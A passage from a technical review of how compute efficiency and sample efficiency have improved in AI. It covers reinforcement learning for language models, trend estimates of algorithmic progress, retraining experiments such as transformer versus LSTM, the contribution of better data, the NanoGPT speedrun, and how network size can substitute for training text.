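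Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that games played inside a world model still count as practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, trained on tens of millions of games against itself. Byrnes argues that if a later version needed only a hundred real games to learn the rules and played all the others inside a world model, the tens of millions would still matter for understanding how it learns, especially in comparisons with people.

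One reply is that people may also rehearse events in their minds, perhaps quickly and without noticing. Byrnes doubts this, and adds that someone absorbed in a memory pays little attention to the outside world, so conscious rehearsal replaces new experience rather than adding to it. But he accepts that these methods are valuable when real data are scarce and computation is plentiful.

The objection changes what a fall in S, the number of samples needed, means, but not S itself, which counts only real steps. An agent that imagines 32 states per decision, as EfficientZero V2 does in control tasks, passes through 3.2 million imagined states in 100,000 real steps, even before it reconsiders old decisions. Its network may learn no more from each example than DQN's did.

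### Rankings with little data and with much data

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that the best methods for small amounts of data need not be the best for large amounts. The argument starts from a known result for a simplified kind of learner. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with ideal play, grows roughly in proportion to

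d√K + √d × I × K.

K is the number of games played, d is the number of features the learner uses to describe a situation, and I is the error that remains no matter how much it plays. The first term is the error from having to learn about all the features, and the second is the error from describing the game imperfectly.

Suppose a simple learner has d = 10 and I = 0.1, and a complex one has d = 100 and I = 0.001. After 10,000 games, the formula gives the simple learner a regret of about 4,200 and the complex one about 10,100. After a million games, the complex learner has the lower regret, at about 110,000 compared with about 326,000 for the simple one.

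Korkmaz found a similar pattern on Atari 100k. The dueling version of DQN, from 2016, had a median score of 0.23. The later designs C51 and IQN do better with 200 million frames, but on this benchmark they scored only 0.09 and 0.05. Many papers on Atari 100k had compared their agents with descendants of these later designs, which made the improvements look larger. DrQ, for example, had a reported gain of 82 percent over such a baseline, but only 11 percent over the dueling agent. Korkmaz also notes that the benchmark's creators picked games on which SimPLe or Rainbow already did well.

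The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The dueling agent had the third-highest mean score of the seven agents Korkmaz tested, behind C51. The theorem shows that rankings can reverse, not that they usually do. Wang and colleagues found that EfficientZero V2 still matched or beat its rivals with more data, although its lead shrank. The shrinking lead is still a reason for caution, because a method that saves many samples on a two-hour test may save far fewer in a long training run.

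### Reinforcement learning for language models

Language models also learn by reinforcement, but for them a sample is usually a whole attempt at a problem. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as one of three main ways to improve a model after pretraining. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

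A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several attempts at the same problem, and the checker gives each a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. When a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, all the attempts in a group of eight fail about 92 percent of the time, and all the attempts in a group of 64 still fail about 53 percent of the time.

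Each attempt also carries little information. If the chance of success is p, a pass-or-fail result provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is one half and only about 0.08 bits when p is 1 percent. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens, and the result doesn't show which of them helped. In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets a separate correction for every token.

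One way to reduce the waste is to use more of the feedback. In *MURPHY*, Soatto (2026) points out that GRPO treats each attempt in isolation and learns only from the final reward. MURPHY extends GRPO to programming tasks where the model receives feedback and tries again, and passes credit from later attempts back to earlier ones.

Another approach is to make each attempt faster and cheaper. Running a short program is quick and exact, so a learned world model would add little to that kind of task. Searching the web is slower, and search companies charge for each query and limit how many an agent can make. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained research agents on a stored collection of documents and web pages instead of live search. The time spent waiting for searches fell from 186 seconds per attempt to 0.8, and the cost of searching from $4,548 to $17.52. When tested on the live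 web, these agents did as well as those trained with live search.

The savings came from cheaper samples, not better sample efficiency. Such savings matter because, as Lambert notes, this stage of training is quickly becoming too expensive for most research groups, as pretraining was by early 2023.

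## Trend studies of language models

Language models have no common training set like ImageNet, and retraining an old model at full size is expensive. Most trend studies therefore use published figures on existing models. Some track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of performance. Others follow Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image models and fit a formula that predicts performance from compute and release date.

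The second method treats any improvement that growth in compute does not explain as software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain. Anything missing from the formula, such as better training text or practice on the test questions, therefore counts as software progress.

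### Tracking the least compute

Ho and colleagues tried this method on three older models: Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher. For each, they looked for later models that reached about the same loss with less compute, and fitted a line to the logarithm of compute over time. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's level of performance, every 5.9 months for GPT-2's and every 6.9 months for Gopher's. The ranges of loss used for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, yet their halving times differ by a factor of 2.5. They therefore did not rely on this method for their main estimate.

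Each line passes through only a few models, so one unusual model can change the slope a lot. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year. It is much more likely that Grok 4 was trained inefficiently than that the whole field improved fivefold in a month.

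Aaron Scher applied the method to recent models in 2025, using an index of benchmark scores. The compute needed to reach each capability level fell by a median of 16-fold per year, but the estimate for one level was 30,000-fold, according to Epoch AI. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

This method measures how quickly developers match an older model with fewer resources. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, because later developers know the target is achievable and can train on the leading model's answers. Rapid catch-up therefore does not show that the best model would improve equally fast if its developer's compute stopped growing.

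### A scaling law with a time trend

For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues extended the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. They assumed that better methods make a network act as if it had more parameters and more training data, and that both effects grow exponentially:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference date. The yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency are g_N and g_D. Replacing N and D in the loss formula with these effective quantities gives the augmented scaling law:

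L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β.

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates for a model of fixed size and data. The compute requirement therefore halves every

ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years.

Ho and colleagues collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with a known size, training set and loss on one of three standard test texts. They kept at most three models from any paper. They let A and B differ between the test texts and left out E because their data were too noisy to estimate it. They chose among about 90 versions of the formula by repeatedly leaving out one model and checking how well the formula, fitted to the rest, predicted its loss.

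The chosen version gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3), rounded to 8 months earlier. This equals a 2.7-fold gain per year (1.8 to 6.3). Adding E back raises the halving time only slightly, to 8.8 months. But Epoch AI later listed the estimate with a much wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, based on updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still quotes a range of 2 to 6.

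If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, it would amount to a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more. Ho and colleagues caution that no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to 22,000-fold. Observing one would require an early model trained with an enormous amount of compute, and such a model probably does not exist.

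"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the transformer improved performance as much as using about 7.2 times more compute would have, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7 times. The central estimate is equivalent to nearly two years of average algorithmic progress.

### Less text or fewer parameters?

The growth rate g_D is the most direct trend evidence on sample efficiency in language models, because it describes how quickly the amount of text needed for a given data penalty falls. The main fit implies that data efficiency grew about 2.5-fold per year and parameter efficiency only about 6 percent per year, which would mean that nearly all the progress came from needing less text.

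However, neither the rate of progress in data efficiency nor the rate in parameter efficiency is significantly different from zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled versions of their data, fits with faster progress in data efficiency had slower, sometimes negative, progress in parameter efficiency. The total varied much less than either part. The two rates are hard to separate because later models were usually both larger and trained on more text, so a fall in loss could come from either penalty.

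The split also depends on how one counts data. The main fit counts the tokens in the training set once, however often the model trains on them. When Ho and colleagues instead counted every token processed, including repeats, the coefficients implied that data efficiency grew about 23-fold per year while parameter efficiency fell by 40 percent per year, which is hard to believe. The estimated halving time for compute fell to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9 months.

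That version excluded about 90 models because their number of epochs was unknown. Assuming one epoch for them brought the halving time back to 9.1 months. Epoch AI also reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes caused most of the gain to be attributed to parameters instead of data.

Even a precise value of g_D would not show whether a model needs fewer tokens because it learns more from each one or because the text is better. The study is therefore weak evidence about sample efficiency, though it is reasonable evidence that compute efficiency rose severalfold per year.

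### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on a standard text mainly reflects pretraining. To compare models on a wider range of abilities, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is the S-shaped function from the image study. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. Two models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both.

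For models with known training compute, they then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b.

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, which were used because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, per year.

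This result depends heavily on k. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so software has to account for more of the observed progress. Estimating k from LLaMA 2 alone gives 0.20 and a 4-fold gain per year, while LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. Estimating k from all models together gives a 2.7-fold gain. But larger models also tend to be newer and have better software, so this approach attributes some of the software's effect to compute.

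Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon instead. This measure, from the research organisation METR, is the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. Their calculation is

software growth = (time-horizon growth / s) − compute growth,

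where each growth rate is the yearly change in a natural logarithm, and s is the rise in log time horizon per unit of log compute when the software stays the same. They estimated s at about 0.45 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

In a rough version of the calculation, time horizons doubled about every seven months, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 per year. Dividing by s = 0.454 gives 2.62, so effective compute grew about 14-fold per year. If physical compute grew 4-fold, software contributed the remaining factor of about 3.4. The published estimate is 3.5, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 37. This estimate includes some gains from post-training, but s comes from only two model families, and most of their time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

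| Study | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law with a time trend | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | k from LLaMA families, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| | k from LLaMA families, models with the best software | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| | k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| | Direct fit to compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
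| | Least compute in ten capability bands | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |
| Scher | Least compute at each capability level | 16× (median) | one level at 30,000× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |

The ranges are not all comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others are the spread between model families or capability levels. The rows also share much of the same data, so their agreement on a severalfold gain is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent studies.

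Two informed guesses fall within the same broad range. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has guessed about 4-fold per year. Anson Ho, lead author of two of these studies, gave a best guess of about 10-fold in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Ho's figure is meant to include all training, not just pretraining.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

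Developers often do not publish training compute, so researchers have to estimate it or omit the model. Many of the omitted models are among the most capable.

Fitting a single time trend also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. If the developers with the best software also use the most compute, the fit attributes some of their software advantage to compute and understates software progress. If more of the later models come from skilled developers, it overstates progress. Epoch AI reports an argument by Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the estimate from one of Ho's papers.

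Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how much developers differ in how efficiently they use training compute. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they used training compute, release period and developer to predict scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The most efficient developer was about 61 times as efficient as small developers. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

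Progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is about 3.5-fold per year between the periods' midpoints, close to the other estimates. But the whole gain had appeared by the middle period. Among the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain was only about 2.2-fold and not statistically significant. That smaller sample is also consistent with a gain of about sevenfold, so it doesn't show that progress was slow.

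In the same data, the least-compute method's results depend heavily on which models researchers include. Among major developers' models, the compute needed to score 15 percent, after correcting for random guessing, fell 50-fold. When Mertens and colleagues added models from small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can also make progress look faster. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of the larger model BERT and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. The 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so only someone who already has the larger model saves this much. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main estimate, and including them changed it only from 6-fold to 5-fold. Companies often do not disclose distillation, so some distilled models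 probably remained in the main estimate.

Developers may also train their models for particular benchmarks. To check for this, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading companies had reported results on with those they had not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, or less than three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison would not detect training that raised scores on both groups without making models more useful.

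Training after pretraining is even harder to measure, because companies publish little about how much compute it uses. Epoch AI lists a one-time gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests from early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic has informally estimated a threefold gain per year for this stage of training, without explaining how it reached the number.

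Finally, the retraining experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that savings grow with the size of the training run, which most of these formulas don't account for. Part of the measured progress may therefore have depended on using more compute.

### The falling cost of using a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examines how the cost of inference, or running a trained model, changed between April 2024 and late 2025. For each model, the researchers multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token that any provider charged. They compared models with similar scores, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

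The price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold per year. Some of this drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. To isolate the effect of better software, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep their prices close to cost. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, a drop of about 3-fold per year remained. Tadepalli gives this figure as 3.22, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

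How fast prices fell varied greatly with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, prices fell 31-fold per year for models in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. On a programming benchmark, there were so few models that the data are consistent with no fall in price.

Other studies report much faster declines. Tadepalli cites one that found prices per token fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year. Comparing prices per token can overstate the saving because reasoning models write many more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over time because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

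These prices are poor evidence about training efficiency, because developers can make a model cheaper to run by training it less efficiently. For example, they can train a small model on far more text than would make the best use of training compute. According to an estimate that Tadepalli cites, 10 to 100 times more training compute can reduce inference compute about tenfold. Conversely, a reasoning model may need less training compute to reach a given score but much more compute for each answer.

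## Experiments that trace where the gains came from

Trend studies can show that later models need less compute, but not why. To find out why, researchers retrain a model with an older component, or on older text, and measure how much more compute it needs. Most of these experiments use very little compute. The largest training runs in the two main studies used about 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. Kimi K2's pretraining used roughly 300,000 times as much compute as the larger of these.

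### Removing one invention at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer that used current techniques, swapped in one older technique at a time, and retuned the learning rate. Then they compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

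| Older technique | Newer technique | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers after each layer | Rescaling them before each layer | 1.87× |
| SGD, a simple rule for updating parameters | AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's update | 1.67× |
| Sinusoidal codes for a token's position | Rotary codes | 1.44× |
| GeLU, a function applied inside each layer | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Other ways of lowering the learning rate | Cosine decay | under 1.05× |

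These savings do not multiply. When the researchers put back four older techniques at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying the losses measured separately gives 3.55-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Removing a single part from a design built around it exaggerates how much that part contributed.

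The largest change they tested was the transformer. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can instead access any earlier token directly. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, including the gains from the smaller improvements in the table.

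At this scale, everything they tested produces a combined gain of less than tenfold. They estimate from other papers that the inventions they left out contribute less than another tenfold. Mixture-of-experts designs, for example, save at most about half the training compute. The total gain is therefore less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

### The transformer's advantage grows with compute

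The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each design:

transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as training compute grows, so its advantage depends on the size of the training run. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with C FLOP. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, which is about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, it rose from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶.

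Most of the smaller inventions showed no such pattern. A transformer with the four older techniques had an exponent of 0.089, so its line is almost parallel to the modern transformer's.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how developers divided compute between network size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most additional compute for larger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the network and its training data should grow at the same rate. By the formula in the retraining study, following the older advice requires almost no extra compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but about 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7 times as much at 10²³. These figures are approximate because the formula uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants rather than the corrected ones.

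Epoch AI, describing an earlier version of the study, put the total gain over an LSTM at more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The latest version, from November 2026, gives 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level of its trend for notable models in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the corrected division of compute a factor of 3.7, and all the scale-independent changes together a factor of 2.6. A factor of about 6.5 in Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain remains unexplained. Better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) or many small inventions could account for it.

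The total is very uncertain because the LSTM experiments ended below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the extrapolation covers five more orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total would be 485-fold or about 36,000-fold, respectively. LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to tune large transformers and published very little about scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

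### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose that every developer switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the amount of compute, which grows tenfold every two years. Suppose also that the transformer is 300 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that its advantage grows at the rate above.

| Year | Compute of the largest run | Efficiency relative to an LSTM | Efficiency relative to a 2018 transformer |
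|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 300× | 1× |
| 2020 | 10²¹ FLOP | about 730× | 1× |
| 2022 | 10²² FLOP | about 1,800× | 1× |
| 2024 | 10²³ FLOP | about 4,400× | 1× |

In this example, nobody has invented anything since 2018, so comparing each new model with a 2018 transformer would show no progress. Someone who used an LSTM as the baseline would instead conclude that compute efficiency doubles every 19 months.

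Ho and colleagues' formula is open to this error because it uses the same exponents for every network. Later, larger transformers do better than those exponents predict, and only the publication-date term can absorb the difference. Steven Byrnes makes the same criticism in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The efficiency gains are real for a developer who keeps adding compute, but they would stop if compute stopped growing. This matters for forecasts of AI research on a fixed stock of hardware.

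### The case for better data

The retraining study used one collection of web text throughout, so it could not test whether better data explains the gains. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data produced most of them. Early language models trained on web pages with little filtering. Developers now discard most low-quality pages, pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and use existing models to generate synthetic text on the subjects they care about. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-written data, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year.

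Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 with nearly the same architecture. Qwen3 also trained on more text, so some of its lead comes from additional compute. Millidge thinks it matters more that Qwen3's training text resembles the tests people use. Llama 2 probably learned more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but the tests don't cover them.

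Millidge calls this evidence "theoretically just vibes" and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data with equal compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a similar test. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using different combinations of the two. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

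At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest model recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, consists of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. For the newest, UltraFineWeb, the developers trained a classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

As in the retraining study, the separate gains overstate the total. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain, but when the researchers changed the data and the recipe together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

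The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently.

Filtering may help less in large training runs, because a large network can absorb poor text that would waste a small network's limited capacity. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to repeat dozens of times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which the best collection gave a tenfold gain, although most common web collections were within threefold of one another. However, the podcast's experiment left out expert-written and synthetic text, which are central to Millidge's argument,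 so it may understate the contribution of data.

Distillation is a particularly powerful way to improve data, because a small model can learn from the probabilities a larger one gives to every possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the one token that actually came next. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold per year, because small models improve as the largest models they learn from improve.

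### Retraining GPT-2 for $73

The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level of performance has fallen about 600-fold in seven years. In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Karpathy reports in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* that a model trained with nanochat, a small open-source program, for three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips now beats GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks. That training run costs about $73.

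Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but does not divide the gain between them. Byrnes offers a rough guess:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware;
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms;
- 2.5-fold from software that makes better use of the chips;
- 8-fold from better data.

Byrnes chose these factors so that they multiply to 600 and did not check them in detail. The figure for data seems reasonable because the benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text, whereas GPT-2 trained on pages linked on Reddit.

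Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, made a similar estimate for an earlier replication, which cost Karpathy $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes about 11-fold of the saving to cheaper hardware, 3-fold to fewer operations, and 2.25-fold to better use of the chips. The chip-use figure is close to Byrnes's, but the hardware figure is nearly twice Byrnes's. If the hardware figure is right, improvements in software and data account for about 55-fold of nanochat's saving instead of 100-fold. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs to these estimates could be off by a factor of four, because OpenAI never published how many passes over the training text were used for GPT-2.

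### The NanoGPT speedrun

Many of nanochat's improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100 chips and about 124 million active parameters. Because the text, hardware and approximate model size are fixed, better data and cheaper chips cannot explain the gains. Every record also comes with its code.

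The NanoGPT speedrun record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold gain over 77 records. Most of the gain came early. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025 and then barely moved until July.

METR (2026) classified the records with the help of an AI model. Techniques that entrants imported directly from existing papers or software contributed 6.7-fold, techniques they adapted contributed 3.0-fold, and techniques they invented for the contest contributed 1.6-fold. The early burst came mostly from catching up with published research, so the 31-fold gain in under two years is weak evidence of how fast researchers invent new methods. Fairly simple changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain.

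A few inventions were more substantial. Muon, a new rule for updating parameters, first appeared in the third record, and the developers of Kimi K2 later adopted it. After January 2025, a third of the records relied on new inventions, compared with one of the first 20. These later gains are small. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 percent gain takes about 16 hours of human labour.

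Gundlach grouped the records by the part of the system they changed and found that changes to the network's architecture contributed most. Gundlach also estimated how many operations each record needed, and found that nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Performing them faster contributed only about 1.1-fold. This looks low, since Byrnes notes that a newer version of one software library alone gave a 9 percent gain, but the starting program was already well optimised, which left less room for improvement.

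The speedrun's improvements show little sign of depending on scale. They save about as much, or slightly less, in a network of 1.5 billion parameters as in one of 124 million. But some are adjustments that work only at one size. Karpathy found with nanochat that settings tuned on small models did not always suit larger ones.

### What better data does to sample efficiency

A model learns more from each token of better data, so in the earlier notation S falls even though the algorithm A is the same. This gain applies only where someone has collected or written the better text. The algorithm still needs as many examples as before to learn a new subject for which only a few hundred exist.

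Even the saving in tokens depends on whether repeated text counts. By Karpathy's figures, the largest GPT-2 model processed about 100 billion tokens in training, and the 2024 replication matched it on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion, an apparent saving of at least threefold. But GPT-2 went through a collection of roughly 10 billion tokens about ten times, while the replication read its text once, so the replication may have used up to three times as many distinct tokens. Gundlach concludes that much of the apparent data progress comes from using data better, by avoiding needless repetition and choosing the right amount of text. Gundlach suspects that higher quality gives only about a 2-fold to 4-fold saving when collections are the same size.

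The speedrun is better evidence that the learner has improved. Training compute is about 6ND, and the rules hold N nearly constant, so a large part of the fall in operations must have come from training on fewer tokens of the same text. For example, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a May 2026 record that added an adjustable gate to the part of the network that uses information from earlier tokens. With the gate, the network reached the target in 30 fewer steps, which cut the time by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds.

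A separate track of the contest counts training steps instead of time. AI agents run by Prime Intellect lowered its record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. If every step uses the same number of tokens, that is a 2 percent gain in sample efficiency. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

### Why neither explanation is enough

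Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, thinks scale dependence and better data both matter, but doubts that either can account for all the measured progress. At Ho's best guess of tenfold per year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a million-fold gain. The two models' algorithms do not look different enough to explain that, so Ho looked for other causes.

Distillation and synthetic data can produce large efficiency gains, but some trend studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude models that relied on them.

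The direct evidence for scale dependence comes mainly from one study of very small models, and the pattern it found could change at larger scales. Even if the extrapolation holds, it implies a yearly gain of only 2.23-fold by Ho's calculation, well below Ho's own estimate. Including more inventions might raise the 2.23-fold figure.

Scale dependence is also a poor explanation for recent gains. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and an advantage that grows with compute cannot explain gains made without more compute. Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause. The two explanations may overlap, because better data could itself make a model's loss fall faster as compute increases.

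## Learning more from a fixed amount of text

Spending on pretraining compute grows about fourfold per year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent. A developer who runs short of text can use more computation to learn more from each token, by building a larger network, training on the same text repeatedly, or training several networks and combining their predictions.

### How far size can replace data

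The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a limit for the first of these options. It adds a size penalty, A/N^α, to a data penalty, B/D^β. With a fixed compute budget of 6ND, making the network 1 percent larger means training on about 1 percent fewer tokens. This cuts the size penalty by about α percent and raises the data penalty by about β percent. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

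αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. If the network then grows without limit, the size penalty disappears. The data penalty can rise to the old total without any increase in loss, so a smaller number of tokens, D′, is enough:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The original exponents, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, give a saving of about 8.5-fold. The corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, 0.348 and 0.366, give about 7-fold. The poorly known constant B cancels out, and changing either corrected exponent by one standard error keeps the saving between 6.6-fold and 7.8-fold. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses a rounder figure of ten in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to argue that larger networks alone could not learn from as little text as people do.

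Most of the saving comes from the first increases in size. If the network is k times the compute-optimal size, the formula gives

D/D′ = [1 + (β/α)(1 − k^−α)]^(1/β).

| Network size (compute-optimal = 1) | Saving in text | Total compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7× | 1.15× |
| 10 | 3.5× | 2.9× |
| 100 | 5.3× | 19× |
| 1,000 | 6.3× | 160× |
| Unlimited | 7.1× | Unlimited |

Doubling the network saves more than 40 percent of the text for only 15 percent more compute. Going from 100 to 1,000 times the optimal size saves much less and multiplies the compute by more than eight.

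### What the derivation assumes

The derivation starts from a compute-optimal network, which has about 20 training tokens per parameter. When developers train a small network that takes little compute to run on far more text than this, the size penalty makes up more of the loss, so a larger network would save more. For a network trained on ten times the compute-optimal number of tokens, the corrected formula gives a 29-fold saving.

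A more doubtful assumption is that the formula holds far outside the range where Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it. Their networks had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula poorly fitted the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, and left them out of their main fit. Some of these runs had losses up to 70 percent higher than others with similar compute. The network of unlimited size would have even fewer tokens per parameter.

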